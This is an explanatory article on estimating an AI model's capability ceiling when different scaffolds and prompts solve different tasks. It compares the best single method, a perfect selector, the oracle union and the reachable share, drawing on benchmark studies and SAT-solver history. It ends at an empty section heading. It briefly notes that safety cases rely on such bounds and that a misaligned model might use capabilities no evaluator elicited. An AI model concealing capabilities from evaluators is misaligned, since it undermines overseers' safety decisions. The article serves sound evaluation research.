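# Estimating a model's capability ceiling when different elicitation methods solve different tasks

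## What is a capability ceiling, and why is there more than one candidate number?

A capability ceiling is an estimate of the most that an AI model can do on some kind of task when someone uses it as well as possible. On a test, it is usually a percentage, such as the share of programming problems the model could solve at best. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups all want such estimates, but a language model has no single level of performance. It may fail a problem when a user takes its first reply, then solve it when a surrounding program lets it run its code, read the error messages and correct itself. Sometimes the reverse happens, and the model solves a problem when asked directly but fails when the more elaborate program misleads it.

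Elicitation is what evaluators do after a model's training to bring out what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. A method is one fixed setup with a specified prompt, scaffold, tools and budget. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its context (the text it has in view at any moment). A method's solved set is the set of tasks it solves in a given run or set of runs.

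Seemingly minor details of a scaffold can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) traces the poor results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

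ARC Prize, which publishes the benchmark, later saw the same thing with a stronger model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context management. These scores reflect how few moves a model needs compared with people, so they are not simply the share of games won. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, the first to compare models like for like and the second to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. This policy suits a leaderboard, but an evaluator still can't tell which figure to treat as a ceiling, or whether a third harness would have lifted GPT-5.6 Sol well past 38.3%.

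### Why evaluators want an upper bound

People want a capability ceiling mostly for safety decisions. A company deciding whether to release a model, or how heavily to guard it, often relies on the claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) find that safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, often assume that a model that shows no sign of a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it.

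A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure could equally mean that the model can't do it or that the prompt was bad. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When another team ran the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A ceiling estimate of 5% would have been too low by a factor of at least 14. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) could describe it as common knowledge that tests give only a lower bound on capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this objection to a real safety case, whose evaluations observed behaviour on specific tasks while its safety claim concerned the absence of a capability.

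Evaluators still have to judge what models cannot do. In June 2026 the independent evaluation group METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's capabilities with these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on the trend across earlier models, information from Anthropic, and its own tests, in which the model had sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chosen poor measures of success. More hard tasks would have helped METR set a bound, but the resulting number would still have depended on how METR ran the model and combined the runs.

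### What it means for a model to have a capability

Philosophers have written at length about what it means to say that a person can do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one strand of that work to AI. On their conditional account, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. A model counts as trying to do X when being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, which does not assume that it has intentions. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked to add 23 and 34. If it is adding, changing one of the numbers should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gets this sum right, but it fails the test, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

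The condition also separates models that attempt a task and fail from models that never attempt it. On this account, training a chatbot to refuse to write hate speech changes how often it attempts the task but usually leaves the ability intact.

A model needs to succeed with some reliability to count as having a capability, because a non-zero chance of success is too weak a standard. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. UNIFORM has a minuscule chance of producing any text, including a correct solution to any problem with a written answer, yet hardly anyone would say it can solve those problems.

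On this account, a model has an ability only if some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling settings, scaffold) lets it succeed reliably across the range of relevant questions. Failure under one bad prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, since another prompt might work. But the same conditions have to work for all the questions, which seems to favour using the best single method's score as the ceiling over counting every task that any method solved.

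That reading is less secure than it looks, because Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to model inputs. A rule that sends algebra problems to one prompt and geometry problems to another therefore counts as one strategy. Formally, so does a rule built with advance knowledge of which prompt will work on each problem. Harding and Sharadin guard against rigged conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, by requiring that the model be trying to do the task. This rules out copying but doesn't limit how much information the rule may use about which method suits which task. Much of the disagreement over ceilings is about how much of that information to allow.

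The ceiling also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin define the model as its trained core and treat prompts and simple scaffolds as circumstances, but they suggest that a scaffold that chains model calls together in complex ways amounts to a new model. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction. When GPT-6 Astra played the puzzle games with a sandbox where it could write and run its own programs, ARC Prize described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

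### Reliability, cost and help

Before anyone can state a ceiling, then, they have to say how often the model must succeed, at what expense, and with whose assistance.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) illustrate the first point in *Beyond Pass@k* with two models that both average 50% on a set of problems. The first solves each problem on half of its attempts. The second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Which model has the higher ceiling depends on the standard for success. If the standard is success at least some of the time, the first model covers the whole set and the second covers half. If it is success on at least 80% of attempts, the first covers none of the set and the second still covers half.

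In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000. Development took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. For early warning, the run surely still counts as a success, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that finding the frontier calls for best-case performance, with people clearing away obstacles unrelated to the capability in question. For a claim about full autonomy, the intervention matters. They also caution that a single success shows a task is feasible but may be weak evidence about a typical attempt, so they recommend also reporting success rates per dollar or over many attempts.

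How much help evaluators should give a model depends on whose use of it they are assessing. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, so an amateur may be unable to use a method that a government laboratory can. Barnett and Thiergart add that for misuse by people, only the capabilities that people can elicit count, whereas a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had elicited.

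Even after settling all of this, evaluators still have to combine the results into one number. *Best Practice*, a guide from the government-backed institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that how an evaluator combines several attempts at one item affects what the evaluation measures. The same is true of combining results from several elicitation methods.

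### Four quantities in rising order

The tasks are numbered i = 1 to N and the methods m = 1 to M. The success chance p(i,m) is the probability that one attempt at task i with method m succeeds. A method includes its budget, tools and permitted help, so p(i,m) reflects them. Evaluators can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them from successes and failures. Four candidate ceilings follow.

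- The best single method has the highest average success chance over all tasks: maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ p(i,m).
- The perfect selector is an imagined chooser that picks the most promising method for each task and runs it once: (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ p(i,m).
- The oracle union is the share of tasks that at least one run of at least one method solves, as judged with the answer key. With one independent run per method, its expected value is (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − Πₘ (1 − p(i,m))].
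- The reachable share is the share of tasks on which at least one method has any chance at all: (1/N) × the number of tasks i with maxₘ p(i,m) > 0.

The first two have a history outside AI evaluation. Computer scientists who study algorithm selection, the problem of choosing the right solver for each instance of a hard puzzle, compare the "single best solver" with an oracle or "virtual best solver". *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) defines the virtual best solver as a perfect selector, which chooses the solver with the best expected performance on each instance. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) says it can be obtained either with a perfect selector or by running every algorithm in parallel. These are equivalent if each solver always gives the same result on the same puzzle. But language models usually produce their answers by random sampling,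 so the two quantities differ, because running three methods in parallel gives three draws and the selector gets only one.

This order always holds for expected values. The selector's average is at least as high as any fixed method's because its chance of success is at least as high on every task. The union's expected score is at least as high as the selector's because the probability that at least one run succeeds cannot be lower than the probability that the run most likely to succeed does, even if the runs tend to fail together. The reachable share is at least as high as the expected union because each task that some method can solve adds exactly one to the reachable count and at most one to the union's expected count, while a task that no method can solve adds nothing to either. In a single unlucky round of runs, the observed union may still fall below a perfect selector's average score.

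The first two quantities are equal if one method is the best choice on every task, and the last three are equal if every success chance is zero or one. The gap between the best single method and the selector therefore arises because different methods suit different tasks, while the gaps above the selector arise from chance.

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks in five groups under three methods: a plain prompt, an agent loop that lets it work in steps, and an agent with tools.

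| Tasks in group | Prompt | Agent loop | Tool agent | Perfect selector | At least one of three runs succeeds | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.999 | yes |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.595 | yes |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Total out of 100 | 37 | 39 | 43 | 51 | about 61 | 80 |

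The tool agent is the best single method at 43%. The selector scores eight points higher, all from the 20 tasks in the second row, where the agent setups hinder the model and the plain prompt does better. The union adds almost ten more points. Half of that increase comes from the third row, where the agent loop and the tool agent are equally good, so choosing between them doesn't help the selector, but a second try solves some tasks that the first one fails. The fourth row adds nothing to the increase because only one method has any chance there.

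The last increase, from 61% to 80%, comes from running each method repeatedly. Five independent runs of each method, instead of one, would already raise the expected union to about 79%. Dragoi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a single method. As k grows, pass@k (the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks) approaches the share of tasks with a non-zero chance of success. Experiments can only make a finite number of attempts, so they have to choose a maximum k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how further training affects what models can solve, uses up to 256 attempts per problem and treats a fall in that score as a shrinking of the "reachable set".

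The zeros in the table are assumed. No finite number of failures could show that a real model's chance of success is zero, and a fourth method might solve some of the last 20 tasks. Counting every task with a chance above zero can also overstate what a model can do. On one set of probability problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that a small model reached a pass@k of 100% when allowed 8,192 attempts. They attribute this to the test set having only 30 possible answers, so that enough guesses will include the right one. They propose counting only the tasks on which the success chance reaches a stated threshold. On a harder version of the same problems, the small model looked strong at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage dropped sharply at 2.5%.

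A threshold makes the reachable share more meaningful, but the share may then no longer be the largest of the four numbers. In the example, any threshold up to 0.4 leaves it at 80%. A threshold of 0.45 cuts it to 70%, and one of 0.6 cuts it to 30%, which is below even the best single method. A small threshold has little effect on the ranking because few of the excluded tasks can count toward the expected union. With a 1% threshold and three methods, at most about 3% of them can.

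## Do different methods really solve different tasks?

A perfect selector can beat the best single method only if a method that is weaker overall solves some tasks that the best one doesn't. To see how often this happens, researchers have held the model fixed and varied the scaffold around it. Some found that different scaffolds solve only partly overlapping sets of tasks, and others found that the choice of scaffold hardly matters. Most of these experiments ran each method once per task, so it is hard to tell whether two methods solved different tasks because of different strengths or luck.

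### Solved sets that only partly overlap

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o but had different prompts, workflows and tools. Each agent attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which involve fixing reported problems in real software projects. The best agent solved 147 tasks (49%), and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184 different tasks, 52 of which all five solved. The oracle union would therefore put GPT-4o's ceiling at 61%, twelve percentage points above the best single agent. Hao and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affects which tasks a model can solve, and that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of one scaffold.

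Newer models show a similar pattern. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used 39 tasks that ask an agent to reproduce a result from a scientific paper, given the paper's code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks in each of two open-source scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but six of the tasks it solved in each scaffold were ones it failed in the other. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, included, it solved each of the 39 tasks in at least one scaffold. GPT-5.4 also solved each task in at least one scaffold, though its score ranged from 51% in CORE-Agent to 97% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The scaffolds may not explain all these differences, because the reasoning settings varied too. Opus 4.5 had extended reasoning switched on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent.

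The logs give some reason to think that the scaffolds have different strengths. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 got 62% of its answers by looking at an image of a figure, compared with 3% in Claude Code. Reading figures worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent resorted to it after giving up on the code. The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Across the three models compared, CORE-Agent accounted for 14 of the 18 cases in which the agent computed the wrong quantity, and OpenCode accounted for all six failures to install required software. One task depended on resolving conflicting software versions, and both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 solved it in OpenCode but failed it in the other scaffolds they were run in. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports that each of three coding scaffolds, including OpenCode, had its own typical way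 of failing with both models tested. Chance is a less likely explanation when the same pattern appears with more than one model.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* results are a smaller case. Epoch AI, a research group with a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, tested GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest. It entered the problems by hand in OpenAI's web app, where the model could search the web and run code, and later repeated the test on its own scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run (13%, a record at the time) and eight in total, so it solved four in both runs. Epoch AI reported the combined figure as pass@2, which treats the two setups as two attempts by the same model.

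### Small differences in average scores

Other experiments suggest that the scaffold makes little difference. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b on scientific tasks in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a chemical sample. Each model worked in two scaffolds: ReAct, a common loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and one built around structured tool calls. After more than 25,000 runs, the researchers attributed 41.4% of the variation they could explain to the models' reasoning ability, 30.1% to the domain and scope of the task, and 1.5% to the scaffold. However, the comparison was likely to attribute more variation to the models than to the scaffolds, because the three models differ widely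 in strength, while both scaffolds are fairly simple loops that feed the results of tool calls back to the model.

Commercial scaffolds don't reliably beat simpler ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR resampled its data to check how stable the ranking was, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's default scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, which is practically a tie, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in the default scaffold in 14.5%. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for a given model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of those differences could be due to chance. The number of tokens (word fragments) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

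Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores that seem to support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across coding scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, although the narrower range mixes two models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also describes the model's abilities as transferring well between scaffolds.

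*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled test on recent models, had a different result. It ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, once Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect, and GPT-5.5's by about 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on those questions. Some of the difference between scaffolds may come from their tools, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

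Average scores are weak evidence of whether two methods solve the same tasks. Opus 4.5 scored the same in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on nearly a third of the tasks.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separate overall strength from strength on particular tasks. Their main dataset has 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model). They split the variation in success into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the task and their combinations. They could not determine whether models or scaffolds differ more in overall strength, but they put an 84% probability on the relative strength of scaffolds varying more from task to task than that of models. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

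This is stronger evidence than any single pair of solved sets because the estimate draws on many models. If a scaffold does well on a task with many different models, luck is unlikely to be the reason. But leaderboards rarely include repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate luck from cases where a scaffold suits a task for only one model. An estimate of that model's ceiling would need to include those cases.

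### Few tasks solved only with tools

Even tools, which seem the method most likely to make new tasks solvable, added few in a test of two small agents that answer questions about images. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which can both write and run code, for example to crop a picture or do a calculation. On 15 benchmarks, Guo and colleagues ran each agent with its tools, ran it again with an instruction to write no code, and ran a third model that they had trained on similar data without any tool use. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two tool-free alternatives, as were 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

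The third model makes the overlap look larger than it would if the model were held fixed. Going by the benchmark-level results, DeepEyesV2 without tools missed about 15% of the questions it solved with tools, and Thyme missed about 9%. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, the shares were 43% and 34%.

Tools may add even less than these figures suggest. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the run with tools corrected an error of the tool-free run 9.3% of the time and introduced a new error 9.4% of the time. For Thyme, the rates were 4.5% and 4.0%. Rerunning one unchanged method would also produce about as many corrections as new errors. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but an average can stay stable while many individual answers change in both directions. They also had another model judge whether each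 tool call supplied new, correct information that the agent used. Among the runs that passed this test, the tool-free agent had solved the same question 60% of the time for DeepEyesV2 and 79% for Thyme.

The result may not extend far beyond agents like these, which often called tools on questions they could answer without them. A coding agent may lose more from being unable to run programs than an image model loses from being unable to crop pictures.

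### Adding a part can make an agent worse

If methods have different strengths, an evaluator might try to combine them in one scaffold with every useful part. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts: an instruction to plan, access to tools, a working memory, a prompt to reason step by step, and a prompt to review each step. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and its score is the share of correct answers. Liu also ran some combinations on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

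| Parts switched on | HotpotQA, small model | HotpotQA, larger model | GSM8K, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tools and review | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Tools, review and step-by-step reasoning | 0.271 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
| All five parts | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, the small model did best with tools alone, averaging 0.233 over ten random seeds, compared with 0.177 for the full scaffold and 0.193 for tools plus the review step. But the review step seemed to help on GSM8K, where the best combination had three parts, and it raised the larger model's score on HotpotQA. The GSM8K and larger-model results are less certain than the ten-seed averages because they come from single runs of 100 questions.

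The parts' effects mostly just added together, although Liu calls the losses "interference". Assigning each part one fixed contribution and summing them accounts for 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Planning lowered scores on average on both benchmarks. These effects nearly disappeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model, whose scores with one to five parts all lay between 0.395 and 0.398.

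Running only the fullest scaffold is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the union, at least with weaker models, because it can miss tasks that a simpler scaffold would have solved.

### Luck can look like complementary strengths

Suppose two identical methods each have a 0.5 chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and they succeed or fail independently. Each solves about 50 tasks. The chance that both solve a given task is 0.25, so on average they solve 25 tasks in common, each solves 25 that the other misses, and together they solve 75. An evaluator who saw only which tasks each method solved could easily conclude that the methods complement each other, although neither is better suited to any of the tasks.

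One check is to give the best single method as many runs as all the methods had between them. In the earlier example of 100 tasks and three methods, one run of each method together solves about 61 tasks on average, and so do three runs of the tool agent alone.

| Tasks in group | Expected solves, one run of each method | Expected solves, three runs of the tool agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
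| 20 (plain prompt works best) | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 (both agents work equally well) | 15.0 | 17.5 |
| 10 (only the tool agent works) | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 20 (nothing works) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60.9 | 60.7 |

A union of 61% therefore doesn't prove that the methods complement each other. The tie doesn't rule that out either, because the plain prompt is better on the 20 tasks in the second row. Using it there gains about as many solves as the evaluator loses by running the tool agent less often elsewhere. The equal-budget check is useful for showing whether variety is worth more than repetition, but it doesn't show whether the methods have different strengths. When methods differ greatly in cost, an equal budget should mean equal spending, not an equal number of runs.

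The SWE-bench results leave the same doubt, because they could arise even if no task suited a weaker scaffold better. In one such scenario, all five scaffolds always solve the same 49 tasks, never solve another 112, and sometimes solve the remaining 139. On each of those 139 tasks, the best scaffold succeeds 70% of the time and each of the other four succeeds 44% of the time. With one independent run each, the best scaffold would solve about 146 tasks on average and each of the others about 110. About 184 tasks would be solved by at least one scaffold, and about 53 by all five. These figures almost exactly match what Hao and colleagues observed. In this scenario, a perfect selector would score 49%, the same as the best scaffold, and the whole twelve-point gain in the union would come from extra attempts.

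It may well be false, since 139 of the 300 tasks are uncertain. Reruns would settle this, but Hao and colleagues compare only one solved set per scaffold.

On the scientific-paper tasks, two independent runs of a method that solves 82% of tasks would differ by luck on at most about 29% of them on average, or 11 to 12 out of 39. That maximum assumes every task has the same 82% chance of being solved. If some tasks are nearly certain and others nearly hopeless, as seems likely, the runs would differ on fewer. CORE-Agent and OpenCode differed on 12, slightly above the highest average that luck would produce. Along with the differences in the logs, this suggests a real difference between the scaffolds, though 39 tasks are too few to be sure.

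### How to tell luck from a real difference

To separate the two causes, an evaluator has to run each method on each task more than once and compare the disagreement between methods with the disagreement between reruns of the same method. Suppose methods A and B solve a task with probabilities a and b, and all runs are independent.

- One run of A and one run of B disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).
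- Two runs of A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b).
- Subtracting the average of the two rerun figures from the first figure leaves exactly (a − b)².

The average of this excess over all tasks is zero only if the two methods have the same success chance on every task. In the coin-flip case, the identical methods disagree on 50 tasks, and so do two runs of either one, so the excess is zero. In the example with three methods, the plain prompt and the tool agent disagree on about 29 tasks. Two runs of the prompt disagree on about 15 and two runs of the tool agent on about 24, for an average of just under 20. The excess is therefore about ten tasks, which reflects a real difference between the methods.

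Some of the excess may be because one method is better overall. The square of the gap between the two methods' average scores gives the size of that part, which is less than half a task in this example. The rest measures how much one method's advantage changes from task to task, which statisticians call a task-by-method interaction.

A common way to test for an interaction is to model the log-odds of success, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as the sum of three terms:

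log-odds of success = strength of the method + easiness of the task + fit between the two

The test is whether the fit terms vary more than they would by chance. With only one run of each pairing, we can't tell a good fit from a lucky run, which is the problem Hardy and colleagues faced. Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. If one method beats another by the same log-odds on every task, its lead in percentage points is large on tasks solved about half the time and small on tasks almost always or almost never solved, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds.

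Even a real interaction between method and task doesn't guarantee that a selector would gain anything. In the invented SWE-bench scenario, the best scaffold leads by 26 points on 139 tasks and ties on the rest. Its lead varies by task, but no weaker method ever beats it, so a selector would gain nothing by switching. An evaluator can check for tasks where a weaker method does better by listing those where it seemed to win and running both methods on them again. Only the new runs should count, because many of the original wins will have been luck.

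Showing a reversal on a single task with reasonable confidence takes roughly 20 runs of each method if one method's chance of success is 0.5 and the other's is 0.1. Two runs per method on each task are enough in principle to estimate the average excess over a whole benchmark, although the margin of error would be wide with only 39 tasks. Some evaluators already collect the necessary repeats. Starace made three attempts per question, and the scaffold comparison in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* used eight samples per task on one benchmark and three on another.

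## What does the union of all solved tasks measure?

Researchers who write programs to solve hard logical problems reported the oracle union long before anyone tested language-model agents. They called it the performance of the virtual best solver. For about fifteen years, many of them treated it as the score a perfect selector would get, although the two can differ when the programs involve chance.

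### From theorem provers to the virtual best solver

Theorem provers are programs that search for proofs, and different provers suit different problems. In 2001, Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner described an imaginary "state-of-the-art" system that could solve every problem that at least one existing prover could solve. *Things you Can't do With a Vampire* (Sutcliffe, 2016) sets out the rating scheme that goes with this idea. A prover counts as a contributor to the state of the art if no other prover solves every problem it solves, and a problem's difficulty is the share of contributors that fail to solve it.

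It was reasonable to treat the set of problems a prover solved as fixed, because extra time and chance changed it little. Sutcliffe found that every prover reaches a point after which more computing time yields few extra proofs, and that 300 seconds was enough to reach it. *The Development of CASC* (Pelletier, Sutcliffe and Suttner, 2002) reports that the field's annual competition, which began in 1996, required provers to reproduce each of their solutions when rerun.

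The name "virtual best solver" seems to come from the 2009 SAT Competition. SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or show that none exist. SAT Competition's *SAT 2009 Competition* (2009) uses the term for both a perfect selector and a parallel run of all the solvers. One track resembles a comparison of scaffolds around one model, because its entries were seven modified versions of the same program, MiniSat. The best version solved 149 of 292 instances, and the virtual best solver solved 169.

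The gap was similar in a larger pool. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best of 35 solvers in the 2014 competition solved 77% of 300 instances, and that choosing the best solver for each instance would have raised this to 92%. Gaps like these encouraged researchers to build real selectors, which use machine learning to predict the right solver from the instance's features. They measured these selectors against the virtual best solver.

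### Why a perfect selector can't match it

Many SAT solvers make random choices as they search, so the same solver may take seconds on one run and an hour on the next. *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) examined how this affects the virtual best solver. Researchers usually ran each solver once on an instance and took the shortest time as the best any selector could achieve.

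But a selector has to choose a solver before the run starts. The solver with the shortest recorded time often got lucky, and it would usually take longer if the selector chose it and ran it again. Let Fₘ(t) be the chance that solver m finishes within time t. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one solver finishes within that time is 1 − Πₘ (1 − Fₘ(t)), which can be much higher than the chance for any one of them.

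Cameron and colleagues isolate the error by imagining a pool of identical solvers, where selecting among them gains nothing. In one version, the running times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds. The shortest of n such times has a mean of 700/n seconds, so a pool of five copies appears to average 140 seconds and a pool of twenty appears to average 35, although a selector would still average 700 with either pool.

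The argument carries over to tasks that a method either solves or fails. Subtracting the perfect selector's score from the union's expected score gives the average error:

(1/N) Σᵢ { [1 − Πₘ (1 − p(i,m))] − maxₘ p(i,m) }.

Suppose five copies of one method each solve a task independently with probability 0.3. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the union covers about 83% of tasks. A selector that chooses one copy to run on each task scores 30%, because every copy has the same 30% chance.

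Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, rewrites the difference on each task in a more revealing form:

(1 − best method's chance) × (chance that at least one other method succeeds).

In the example, the difference is 0.7 × 0.76, or 53 percentage points. It is zero if the best method always succeeds or no other method ever does, and large when several methods each have a moderate chance of solving the same tasks.

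Even one randomised solver can distort running times if the pool contains another solver. Suppose one solver always takes 100 seconds, while another takes 10 or 1,000 seconds with equal probability. The selector with the lowest average time always picks the steady solver and takes 100 seconds. The shortest recorded time is 10 seconds half the time and 100 seconds otherwise, an average of 55 seconds. With pass-or-fail results, the error occurs only if at least two methods have uncertain outcomes on the same task.

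The product formula also assumes that the runs succeed or fail independently. Chen shows how much this assumption matters. If two methods each have a 50% chance of solving a task, the union is 50% when they always succeed together and 100% when they never succeed together. Separately sampled model outputs are normally independent, but a shared fault, such as an outage of a website that all the agents need, would make them fail together. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the union from the success chances alone.

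### How much of the gap was luck

To measure the error in practice, Cameron and colleagues collected SAT solvers from competitions between 2007 and 2014 and looked for kinds of instances on which randomised solvers did well. Randomised solvers made up 81% of the virtual best solver's choices on randomly generated instances, but only 4% on industrial instances, where they could cause little error. The main experiment used 21 randomised solvers on 50 of the random instances and 12 randomised solvers on 44 small but difficult instances. Each solver ran 50 times on every instance, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run.

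They then computed the virtual best solver in two ways. For the traditional figure, they picked one of the 50 runs of each solver at random and kept the fastest of those runs. For the corrected figure, they found the solver with the best average over all 50 runs on each instance and used its results. They repeated both calculations on 10,000 bootstrap samples, sets of instances drawn at random with replacement from the originals, to see how much the figures depended on the instances chosen.

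Over a wide range of time limits, the traditional method made it look as if about 10% more instances would be solved. On the random instances, Cameron and colleagues also compared average running times, counting each unsolved run as 50,000 seconds.

| How solvers are chosen | Penalised average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Fastest of one run per solver (traditional) | 5,961 |
| Solver with the best average on each instance (corrected) | 8,367 |
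| Best single solver on all instances | 21,350 |

Perfect selection seemed to save 15,389 seconds per instance compared with the best single solver, but the corrected saving was 12,983 seconds. So about 16% of the apparent gain was luck, and the rest reflected real differences in what the solvers were good at. The overestimate grew with the number of solvers in the pool and shrank when the researchers averaged more runs of each solver.

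An inflated benchmark also makes real selectors look worse than they are. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) describes a scale on which 0 means matching the virtual best solver and 1 means matching the best single solver. With the traditional figures above, a flawless selector would score about 0.16, which would lead its developers to look for errors that don't exist.

Chen measured the same kind of error for language models, using 30 stored answers to each question from each of 11 open models. The pool combined different models rather than different methods for one model, but the arithmetic is the same. The union scored higher than a perfect selector by 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 3.5 on MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The models ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more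 alike and probably kept the differences small.

A follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), tested three models, two of them newer reasoning models, and found a difference far below 3.5 points on MATH-500. The models, pool size and test protocol had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to better reasoning alone. We can infer little from either result about agents on long tasks, where success may be far less repeatable.

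### Bias that survives the correction

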